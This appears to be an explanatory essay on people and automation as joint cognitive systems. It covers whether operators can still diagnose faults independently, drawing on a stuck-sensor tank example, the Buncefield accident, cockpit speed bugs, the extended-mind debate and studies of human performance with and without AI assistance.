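# People and automation as one cognitive system, and whether people can still diagnose faults on their own

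## The question and a simple example

Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, can describe an operator and an automatic machine as separate parties, each with its own abilities and weaknesses, or as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts toward a goal. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods built cognitive systems engineering on the second description in the early 1980s, with work such as air traffic control and running nuclear plants in mind. If the operator and machine are one system, does it matter whether the operator could have diagnosed a problem alone when the machine's designers did not plan for the situation and help is far away?

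### A tank with a stuck sensor

A simple example is a small plant in which liquid enters a tank through a valve and drains from the bottom to a process that uses it. The tank is 4 metres high with a floor of 10 square metres, and the target level is 2 metres. An automatic controller compares a sensor's reading of the level with the target, opening the inlet valve when the reading is low and closing it when the reading is high. The process draws 20 cubic metres an hour, so the valve normally lets in the same amount and the level barely changes. One operator looks after the tank and has many other duties.

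One afternoon the level dips slightly and the sensor's float jams at 1.9 metres. The controller opens the valve a little, and the real level climbs back past 2 metres, but the reading stays at 1.9. Like other common controllers, this one adds up a shortfall for as long as it lasts, so it keeps opening the valve until 50 cubic metres an hour are flowing in. That is 30 more than are flowing out, enough to raise the level by three metres an hour, and the liquid reaches the rim about forty minutes later. Throughout, the controller has responded to a reading of 1.9 metres as it was designed to. The same rule would have emptied the tank if the float had jammed at 2.1 metres, and if it had jammed at exactly 2.0, nothing would have happened until the demand changed.

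The controller has no information about the tank's level except the sensor reading. The operator's screen shows 1.9 metres because it uses the same sensor, and a high-level alarm on that sensor will not sound as the tank overfills. But the valve is wide open, a flow meter on the inlet (if there is one) reads 50, and anyone who climbed the ladder would see the liquid. The plant as a whole detects the overfilling only if a person or device compares one of these facts with the level reading and finds that they cannot both be right.

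Something similar happened on the night of 10 December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by the two agencies that jointly regulated major accident hazards there, gives the times. Petrol had been flowing into a 6-million-litre tank since the evening. At 03:05 the level display went flat while the tank kept filling. Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so they could not sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it did not work because contractors had left off its padlock, not knowing what the padlock was for. Petrol was spilling by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people. Tanker drivers and members of the public had noticed the white cloud and alerted the staff.

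At Buncefield, people managed the filling using alarms, and no automatic controller was moving a valve. But the case shows fairly exactly who could have known that the level reading was wrong. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, but the depot had not upgraded. The supervisors might have doubted the flat reading if they had known how fast petrol was arriving, but they had no access to the flow data for this pipeline because others controlled the pipeline from elsewhere. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

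Three days later, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri failed. Rogers and Watkins partly blamed level sensors that had malfunctioned or that staff had placed or programmed wrongly. This case is more like the tank, because an automatic shutdown was supposed to stop the pumps at a set level. That October, staff had noticed that the sensors had shifted and were reading low. They lowered the shutdown level by two feet to compensate, but this did not prevent the failure.

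### The terms

The tank's controller is a piece of automation. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the word as a device or system doing by itself what a person used to do. A textbook chapter, also called *Automation*, quotes a wider definition that includes jobs a person could conceivably do and jobs the machine does only in part. The difference is relevant here because if someone once held the level by hand, somebody at the plant may remember how the tank behaves, but if the controller came with the plant, perhaps nobody ever learned this.

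A controller's design envelope is the range of conditions and faults for which its makers specified and tested it. For the tank, it would include ordinary swings in demand and probably a dead sensor. In many plants a healthy sensor never sends less than 4 milliamps, so when a cut wire drops the signal below that, the controller can hold the valve and raise an alarm. A jammed float, however, sends a signal that a healthy sensor could also send. If the makers did not plan for that, what the controller does next is beyond-design behaviour, and it may not look odd to anyone. The FAA chapter distinguishes a fault in the algorithm from false data going into it, and says users should be able to tell them apart. The tank's operator needs this distinction because replacing the controller would not free the float.

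How much this matters depends on what is around the tank. Tight coupling, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow made central to the study of accidents, means that parts of a process are linked with so little slack that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can pause the process. Two plants could have the same controller, with the same design envelope, and still differ in this respect. In one, the tank sits in a basin that can hold a day's overflow, so the operator can telephone the manufacturer and wait for an engineer. In the other, it sits above a furnace, and the operator has only forty minutes to notice the problem and act.

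Independent diagnosis means working out what is wrong, and what to do, without relying on the automation whose behaviour is in doubt. The operator may still use a dipstick, a flow meter, a colleague on the telephone or another computer, provided that none of them gets its information from the jammed float. The Buncefield supervisors' display and three alarms all depended on that float, so they counted as one source.

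The FAA chapter divides fault handling into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. For the tank, these would be noticing that something is off, finding that the float has jammed, predicting that the liquid will reach the rim in forty minutes, and closing the valve by hand. Independent diagnosis covers finding the fault, predicting its effects and choosing a remedy, but not carrying out the remedy.

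### What independent diagnosis is not

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) distinguishes manual control skill from the mental work of diagnosis. In this example, manual control skill is the ability to work the valve so that the level reaches its target without overshooting. Even a highly skilled operator who switches the controller off and steers by the screen will open the valve, because the screen shows 1.9 metres, and the tank will flood. A newly hired chemist might correctly work out that the float has jammed but then balance the flows badly.

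Watching the display is not enough either. An operator who never looks away sees a level slightly under target and very steady, which looks much like good control. To diagnose the fault, the operator needs some expectation to compare the reading with, for instance that a working sensor's reading is never quite this steady.

Suppose the plant buys an assistant program that reports a low level, recommends opening the inlet valve and waits for the operator to confirm. The operator sees that the recommendation agrees with the screen and presses the button. The plant's records now show a human decision, although the program and the screen both relied on the same float. Human expertise is useful in a checking arrangement when it catches more errors, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out, but a person's approval does not by itself catch any.

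### The dispute

Some researchers hold that an operator like this one and the controller form one cognitive system. Both contribute to holding the level, so researchers should study and improve the pair. This view leads to an objection to the common demand that operators understand what their machines are doing: if the ability belongs to the pair, it need not depend on what each member knows, just as an orchestra doesn't need every player to know the oboe part. One reply is that both points are correct but don't settle every case. According to this reply, when a process is tightly coupled and an accident would be grave, the automation may meet a condition outside its design envelope when no help can arrive in time. Someone on site must then be able to diagnose the fault alone and intervene.

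Engineers have worked with both ideas for a while. The FAA chapter recommends training and design that join user and automation into one distributed cognitive system. It also forbids systems that depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has worn down, that users cannot recover safely when the automation fails. It calls for a balance between efficiency and the ability to recover, but doesn't specify what that balance should be.

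### Two questions that need different tests

The question "Does the pair perform well?" is about the tank with everything running. One could answer it by recording the level for a year and counting the hours within ten centimetres of the target. The score would be excellent, but it might be just as good if the operator had done nothing all year. A harder test of the same question would be to jam the float on purpose and see whether the pair stops the flood by any means.

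Testing whether a person could cope without the machine requires taking its help away. For example, a researcher could put an operator at a simulator, freeze the level reading, leave the other instruments working, and ask the operator what is wrong.

The two results can disagree in either direction. A plant with a good cross-checking alarm may pass the jammed-float test even if its operator has no idea why the alarm went off. Another operator may reliably find jammed floats on the simulator but miss a real one at work, because the controller there has always been right and nobody looks for faults.

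Education researchers faced the same two questions in the classroom. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, named the two things one might test. A student of medieval history working alone is a "person-solo", and the same student with a well-organised notebook is a "person-plus". Perkins suggested that it makes no difference in principle whether knowledge is in the head or in the notebook, as long as the student can retrieve it equally well. But he made an exception for what he called higher-order knowledge, such as problem-solving strategies, which people need from moment to moment in changing surroundings and should carry in their heads.

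The second question is easy to answer wrongly, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains for people who check factual claims with AI. If people's scores fall when the tool is taken away, the fall measures what the tool was contributing at that moment. It does not show that the tool made anyone worse, since they may never have been any better. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who practised with the tool and people who practised without it, testing both groups later, on new cases, without the tool. Likewise, finding that the tank's operator cannot cope today would not show that years of automatic control are the reason.

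A person's score with help can be a misleading guide to how well they perform alone, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave novices one puzzle with an AI adviser, which the researchers had supplied with the best next move, and then two similar puzzles without it. With the adviser, players finished the first puzzle holding 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for a group that never had one. The two groups did about equally well on the later puzzles, so the help had no measurable effect on later performance. But among the 97 advised players in the comparison, those who scored higher with help tended to score lower alone (a rank correlation of −0.31). Of the 29 who did well with the adviser, 11 also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly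 with it. A likely reason is that players could get a high first score quickly by asking for the move and playing it. These were beginners in a short session, and trained operators may be quite different.

In some studies, AI raises average performance while people use it and lowers it afterwards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 secondary-school pupils. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but they later scored 17 per cent below the control group in an exam without it. Participants in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also solved fewer problems than a control group, and skipped more, once the AI was removed, though a higher drop-out rate among the controls may have inflated the gap. Karny and colleagues, whose study Trattner cites, however,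 saw a benefit during use and detected no loss of skill afterwards.

The two scores can differ widely even when everyone has behaved sensibly. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very informative automatic checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails after a long period in which keeping up practice did not seem worthwhile. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. Ranking the two organisations by their performance with the checker would therefore give the wrong order for their performance when it first fails. These figures are simulated from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, not measured in a real organisation.

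Gan and Gan recommend that a test without the checker use new cases whose right answers other people have already established, and that it mix sound cases with faulty ones. Otherwise an operator who declared every sensor broken would get full marks. They add that the test needs a time limit if it is meant to support a claim about timely response. The limit for the tank above the furnace is forty minutes, so an operator who names the jammed float after fifty is correct but too late to keep the plant from flooding.

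## How a person and an automated agent can form one cognitive system

Operators need some idea of how their machine works, and designers build some idea of the operator into the machine. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted in 1999), Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to match operator and machine in cognitive as well as physical functions. They proposed treating the pair as one cognitive system, meaning an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions.

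*Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, an essay on the history of the field, quotes the original claim that a person is obviously a cognitive system, a machine may or may not be one, and the two together definitely are. That claim is somewhat trivial, since any group that includes a person contains something that can plan. The more interesting version is that the pair has abilities neither member has alone, because those abilities come from how the members coordinate.

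By 2005 the two had broadened their definition of a cognitive system to anything that changes its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of their later books). This roughly means keeping order where disorder would otherwise grow. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system more plainly as one that can control what it does. Most living organisms can do this, and so can some machines.

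For the tank in the earlier example, order means a level of 2 metres. The controller alone hardly qualifies as a cognitive system, because its rule doesn't change with experience. But if the operator starts checking the inlet flow every hour after a flood, the pair has changed its behaviour because of experience. It therefore counts as a cognitive system, even though the controller has learned nothing.

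### The machine expert and its assistant

A person and a machine can form one system and still work badly together. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) illustrates this with an imaginary machine expert, a computer program that solves problems such as diagnosing faults. The user starts a session and gathers the data the program asks for. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification. The user either acts on the solution or overrules it. The program's makers judge it by how often its solutions are right.

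Woods thought that the makers of these programs had designed a joint system without realizing it. They had given the program the problem to solve and left the person to act as an interface between the machine and its environment, collecting data and filtering out bad answers.

Filtering the program's answers is difficult. Users are responsible for the outcome and formally have the authority to overrule the program, but in practice they can only accept or reject its answers. Woods saw a danger that they would either reject everything or accept everything, the latter because a mistaken override could have consequences too serious for them to risk. In 1985, researchers knew very little about how much expertise someone needs to recognise a wrong answer or a case beyond the program's abilities, or how anyone would keep that expertise while the program did the diagnosing. Users could solve each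 problem themselves and compare answers, but then they would be doing the whole job a second time.

Woods quotes an account of engineers who used a program to lay out integrated circuits. When the program finished with five wires still unconnected, the engineers had to rethink the problem from the beginning, because they didn't know why it had put anything where it did.

Woods wanted designers to define the system as the person plus the machine, and to aim for a pair that performs better than either could alone. Adding a person doesn't guarantee this. Woods cites mathematical models in which a person checks the alarms from an automatic monitor. In these models, the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm, the person's workload, and how the person checked the alarms.

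Studies of people advising other people suggested how a better machine adviser might work. Alty and Coombs studied computer users getting help at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that was similar to the user's but not the same. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods therefore favoured programs that comment on the user's own plan, warning of side effects or pointing out conditions the plan requires.

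The assistant program in the tank example is a small machine expert. When the operator plans to open the valve, a program of the kind Woods preferred might point out that 50 cubic metres an hour are already coming in, which is odd if the level is not rising.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes a system in which people and equipment successfully divide cognitive work. The equipment is mostly simple: a weight display, some printed cards and a few sliding markers.

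An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats, normally at the front of the wings, and flaps, normally at the back. They do this in stages, each with a minimum safe speed. Below that speed, the aircraft gets too close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The crew can't extend everything early, because air at high speed puts heavy loads on the flaps. The crew therefore needs fairly exact speeds, which change with the aircraft's weight.

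On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew usually starts preparing the landing speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, finds the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet, and places it where both pilots can see it. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot reads the numbers aloud, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial to those numbers.

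As the aircraft slows, the needle moves towards the first marker. The pilot flying sees it getting close and calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle. During the final checklist, each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they agree.

An orange marker also shows the target speed for the last part of the approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots use this as a quick check, but the width of the base isn't in the specifications for the Boeing 757/767 instrument, according to the engineer who wrote them and spoke to Hutchins.

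The crew's preparations leave the speeds in several places at once:

| Where | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | Speeds for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds | The aircraft's working life |
| Card on display | The chosen weight and its speeds | This landing |
| Spoken numbers | The same speeds | A moment |
| Markers on two dials | Four speeds, as positions | This approach |
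| Pilots' memories | Perhaps some or all of the speeds | Unknown |

Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a record, keeps it, and uses it later to organise what they do. The pilots may also remember the numbers themselves, but the procedure doesn't rely on this. Once they have set the markers, they don't need to read the scale, but they do need to know which flap setting goes with each marker, because this isn't printed on the dial. Hutchins objects to calling the markers memory aids because they replace the task of recalling and comparing numbers with the easier one of seeing whether a needle is near a marker, rather than improving the pilots' recall. Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019), in *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, later examined similar changes in another cockpit case study, such as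 when a spoken message becomes a visual one or the meaning of a reading becomes a distance on a dial.

Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds. But the account of the landing is simplified and based on an airline's manual, so it mainly explains how the system works under ordinary conditions.

The cockpit's many cross-checks are good at catching slips, such as a misread card or a misplaced marker. But every speed in the table, apart from whatever the pilots remember from other flights, comes from one weight reading. If that reading were wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and both sets of markers would all agree on the wrong speeds. To catch the error, a pilot would need a separate idea of how heavy the aircraft should be. Buncefield's display and three alarms had the same weakness.

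### Otto's notebook

Hutchins treats the cockpit as a system that remembers, but he does not say that the cards are part of anyone's mind. Clark and Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory.

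"The Extended Mind" argues that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit.

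An object must be more than useful to qualify. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without checking it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition is necessary.

These conditions don't require the information to be true. Clark and Chalmers describe a second Otto who has mistakenly written 51st Street, so he believes the museum is there and walks to the wrong place. An operator who always uses the tank's screen, reads it easily and never doubts it also comes close to meeting the main conditions. This operator believes that the level is 1.9 metres.

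They also consider the worry that tools are too easy to separate from people. They have some sympathy with it, but point out that brains lose abilities too, for instance through sleep, drink or injury. They think it is enough for a resource to be generally there when someone needs it. That may be a sensible standard for deciding what belongs to a mind, but it is a poor one for the tank above the furnace, where the operator has to cope on the rare occasion when the usual resource fails.

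Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), reject the whole argument. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a notebook can affect Otto's thinking without being part of it, just as a nerve can make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process itself. Thinking involves representations that have meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean. They admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive.

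In the same book, Clark replies that a single nerve cell in a monkey's brain doesn't think about spirals either, yet it can be part of the system that sees them. The conditions determine when an object belongs to such a system, and they don't require the object itself to think. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages to read later. Most people would count these pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though the meaning of the print depends on convention.

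Clark's reply handles the pencil example fairly well, but it depends entirely on the conditions, which others have found too weak. Adams and Maher agree in *Cognitive Spread* that the main argument contains no fallacy, but they would count a pair as one thinker only if its activity involves meaning and the system as a whole takes responsibility for that activity. Woods's machine expert and its user would probably not qualify, because the user bears all the responsibility.

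Adams and Aizawa supported their case against Clark partly by observing that electronic devices could not process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive cars. AI systems now do all three, which weakens that part of the case, though Adams and Aizawa could still reply that these systems work on different principles from the brain.

### Whether language models qualify

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such users are now less unusual. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31 per cent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Clark welcomes the development in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems from biological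 and non-biological parts.

Margondai and colleagues see a problem with the automatic-acceptance condition. Otto doesn't check his notebook against other sources, but people should check a language model's answers, because these can sound certain and still be wrong. They conclude that someone who uses a model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind into it. They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance and draws attention to risks such as dependence and loss of skill.

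Clark and Chalmers described what Otto does, but Margondai and colleagues are concerned with what a sensible user ought to do, which changes the condition slightly. A careless user could meet the original condition by believing every answer, while a careful user who checks them would not. So the user whose mind has most clearly extended into the model may also be the one least likely to notice its mistakes. Better models would make automatic acceptance more reasonable, but they would not help a user recognise the answers that are still wrong.

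In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) mainly ask whether a searchable store of documents can become part of an extended language model. They connected a model to a store of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, the program finds the most similar passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Smart and colleagues decided that the store had not become part of an extended model, which leaves open whether a model can become part of its user.

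Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that extension is the wrong description for some uses of language models. A person and a model can produce what they call "midtended" agency, which is closer to forming an intention than to using a tool to carry one out. If they are right, someone checking the model's contribution might also have to check where the plan came from.

### Which claim matters for safety

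People can mean three things when they say that a person and a machine form one cognitive system: that researchers should study the two together, that the machine is literally part of the person's mind, or that engineers should design the two as a whole. Someone can accept any one of these without the others.

Studying the two together is a choice about the unit of analysis. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts this approach, which follows thinking across people and tools, with the extended-mind question of what belongs to one individual. The choice doesn't prevent anyone from looking at individuals as well. Hutchins describes the same landing three times: as a procedure, as a process outside the pilots and as one inside them. For safety, the wider view is useful because it shows where information comes from, including when several displays depend on one sensor. It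 doesn't settle what the operator needs to know when that sensor fails. (The related idea of distributed situation awareness, that knowledge of what is going on can belong to the whole system, raises the same issue.)

The claim about minds has much less practical effect. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the disagreement as being about whether some parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Shapiro's (2009) *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition* notes that critics of the claim distinguish an extended cognitive system from extended cognition, so someone could accept that the operator and controller form a system without accepting that the controller does any thinking. Two engineers who disagreed about this would still have the same reasons to install a second level sensor. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who rely on online AI become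 vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes it unavailable, which also doesn't depend on who is right about minds.

The claim about design is the most directly relevant to safety, because design affects what the operator can see and do. In their 2005 book, as Bade reports, Hollnagel and Woods distinguish tools that amplify a person's abilities from tools that interpret the world for them. A dipstick amplifies because it lets the operator feel for the liquid, while the tank's screen interprets, and an operator with nothing else may understand only what it displays. Hollnagel and Woods call this limited understanding "shallow knowledge" and want designers to build tools that amplify.

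Jens Rasmussen, another founder of the field, thought that even when a person and automation are designed as one system, the person still needs to be able to diagnose faults. According to *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, he expected automatic control systems to meet situations that their designers had not foreseen, and thought that human supervisors would then have to detect the problem, diagnose it and intervene, making up new rules if necessary. Better displays were meant to help them do this. Rasmussen also warned that a designer who wrongly predicted how operators would make decisions could leave them worse off than with the old equipment.

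## Why the pair's ability need not rest on what each member knows

In their study of an airline cockpit, Edwin Hutchins and Tove Klausen remarked that whether the passengers live depends on the performance of the whole system rather than the skill of any one pilot. It doesn't matter to the passengers which pilot remembers the landing speed, or whether either does, as long as the aircraft never flies too slowly. Rasmussen, by contrast, expected the human supervisor to diagnose what the automation could not.

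According to Salmon (2021–22) in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, no single person or machine in a system that combines people and technology has all the awareness that the system needs. If so, nobody can meet a demand that each member understand everything. Even a weaker demand, that each member understand as much as possible, would leave less time for other things. An operator who spends hours learning how float gauges fail can't spend those hours on something else, perhaps something that no machine at the plant can do.

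Suppose the tank has a cross-checking alarm, and the operator has a standing instruction to close the valve and phone an engineer when it sounds. The pair will stop the flood even if the operator does not know that the float has jammed, or that the tank has a float at all. An inspector would therefore be wrong to fail the plant because its operator knew little about floats.

### A fire crew and a gas meter

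Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, whose model is the most widely cited, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection, and places all of them in a person's mind. The theory of distributed situation awareness uses the same levels, but in it the knowledge belongs to the whole system, and the members need not share it.

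*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the theory with a fire crew and a hand-held gas analyser. The analyser measures a toxic gas, compares the amount with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, judges the high level dangerous and decides to leave the building. The incident commander is watching the firefighter, not the display. Seeing the firefighter pause in the doorway, the commander concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander can give the right order without knowing which gas it is or how much of it is present.

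The theory rests on six proposals:

1. People and devices both hold situation awareness, at least in the sense that they hold information relevant to the situation.
2. They have different views of the same scene.
3. Whether two members' views overlap depends on their goals.
4. Members may communicate through behaviour and custom as well as words, like the firefighter pausing in the doorway, though this can cause problems for newcomers.
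5. Situation awareness holds loosely coupled systems together.
6. One member may compensate when another's awareness gets worse.

The objection depends most on compensation. A firefighter who hasn't noticed the gas can still get out if the analyser, a colleague or the commander gives a warning. But Stanton and colleagues say only that one member *may* compensate for another, and their example suggests a limit. The commander learns about the gas from the firefighter, who learns about it from the analyser. If the analyser's sensor has failed, all three go wrong together, much like the display and alarms at Buncefield. The commander could then compensate only by using other evidence, such as a colleague's coughing. The proposals also don't address tightly coupled systems, where a warning may arrive too late to use.

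Stanton and colleagues leave individual knowledge to other theories, without dismissing it. They argue that adding up separate accounts of each member would not explain the whole system.

### Different views of the same battle

Stanton and colleagues think it is often a mistake to give every member of a team the same picture of the situation, because members with different jobs need different information. They studied this in simulated control rooms for Type 23 frigates at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training school. An observer sat behind an officer, listened to the radio traffic and recorded gestures and handwritten notes. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions in each battle, picked out the items of knowledge involved, and drew them as a network showing which items were in use at each stage.

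The officers in charge of the battle sat close together but talked mostly through headsets. They usually used one radio network for the surface and underwater battles and another for the air battle. They still shared some information by building a common picture from the screens in front of them and pointing at the screens to clear things up.

The officer of the watch had a quite different view from the bridge, where he or she kept a lookout by eye and steered the ship. The officer could overrule a manoeuvre ordered by the control room if it looked dangerous. That power would be much less useful if the officer had only a copy of the control room's picture. Besides saving effort, different views can let one member catch another's mistake, provided that the views come from different evidence.

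The frigate study described an existing way of working and did not compare it with another, so it can't establish that crews with less overlap fight better. Some overlap clearly helps in other work. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports three studies of pairs doing physical tasks, in which a shared view of the work kept the partners aware of the state of the task and made it easier for them to establish what they were talking about.

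Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) conclude in *State-of-Science* that the aim should be "compatible" awareness. Two pilots may hear the same instruction from air traffic control, but the one flying uses it to steer and the one monitoring uses it to check. Their views differ but are compatible enough for the flight to continue. Stanton and colleagues accept that incompatible views threaten safety. It is easier to recognise such views after an accident than to specify beforehand how much two people's views can differ.

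### What a recall test measures

If awareness belongs to the whole system, testing people's memory is a poor way to measure it. Suppose two teams plan the same mission, one by voice alone and the other with maps and messages on shared screens, and the voice-only team later recalls more of the plan. The other team may have recalled less simply because the information was on its screens. Equating awareness with recall would imply that a team can become more aware by giving up its screens.

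If all the equipment failed halfway through the mission, the voice-only team might have an advantage, since its members would remember more of the plan. But remembering the plan wouldn't necessarily enable them to work out what had gone wrong with it.

The 2017 review makes a similar argument about the speed markers on the airspeed dial. It claims that pilots who had set the markers would be unable to report the speeds if a researcher asked, and raises the question of whether this means they have poor awareness. Hutchins had been more cautious, leaving open how much the pilots remembered. Either way, a crew that was flying safely could score low on a recall test. The test would still help show what the crew could do after losing the markers.

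### Knowing whom to ask

The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term "transactive memory" for the way people who live or work together leave some of the remembering to one another. Each member keeps part of the knowledge and has some idea of who has the rest. Stanton and colleagues have a similar idea, "meta-SA", which is knowledge within the system about what its other members know. For example, the tank's operator may not know when anyone last serviced the float, but can call the technician who does.

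In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) extend the idea from people to machines, citing a 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues. The study found that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Margondai and colleagues point out that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. This leaves the effect on memory in doubt, but it doesn't much weaken the case for dividing up knowledge, since offices run on files that nobody has memorised.

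A greater difficulty in the tank case is that people ask for help only when they think they need it. The operator has the technician's number, and the technician understands jammed floats well, but the screen shows a level only slightly under target, so the operator has no reason to call. Knowing whom to ask helps only after the operator has taken the first step of the diagnosis, which is to suspect that something is wrong.

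### Calculators and other earlier tools

The history of earlier tools is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that people will lose the ability to do work they hand to a tool. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of calculators in classrooms, Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review of 79 studies and Ellington's 2003 review of 54. Both found that calculators improved pupils' skill at working sums and solving problems. In Ellington's review, the improvement was clearest when pupils could also use the calculator in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed but showed no sign of harm.

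Those pupils were also learning mathematics from a teacher, so they had some idea of what the answer should look like. The tank operator is worse placed if nobody at the plant ever held the level by hand. Calculators seldom give wrong answers, so the reviews provide little evidence on whether pupils would notice one.

Evidence from outside the classroom is mixed. A 2025 review by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people in cognitive decline stop using computers. A smaller study by Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. Both results could be right, because general cognitive health is different from the ability to find one's way without a map. The second kind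 of result is more relevant to a plant manager, because an operator with an excellent memory may still be unable to find a jammed float.

Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might not follow the reassuring pattern, because it takes over composing answers, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation. They present this as a hypothesis with only early, limited support.

### When the pair beats its better member

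If ability belongs to the pair, it would be useful to know how often the pair is more able than either member. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Margondai and colleagues give the main figures from this analysis as differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect of working together |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
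| Pair against whichever member was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone, a possibility Woods had already raised. The pairs gained from working together in tasks where the person was stronger than the AI.

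These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the experiments came before modern language models, and many used simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular pair will perform.

Some later results show the same weakness. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for physicians without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians gained little, if anything, from access to a more accurate system. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues likewise gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and their average performance did not improve. People can also rely too much on an AI. When Dratsch and colleagues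 gave radiologists wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, the radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists, but they were still misled.

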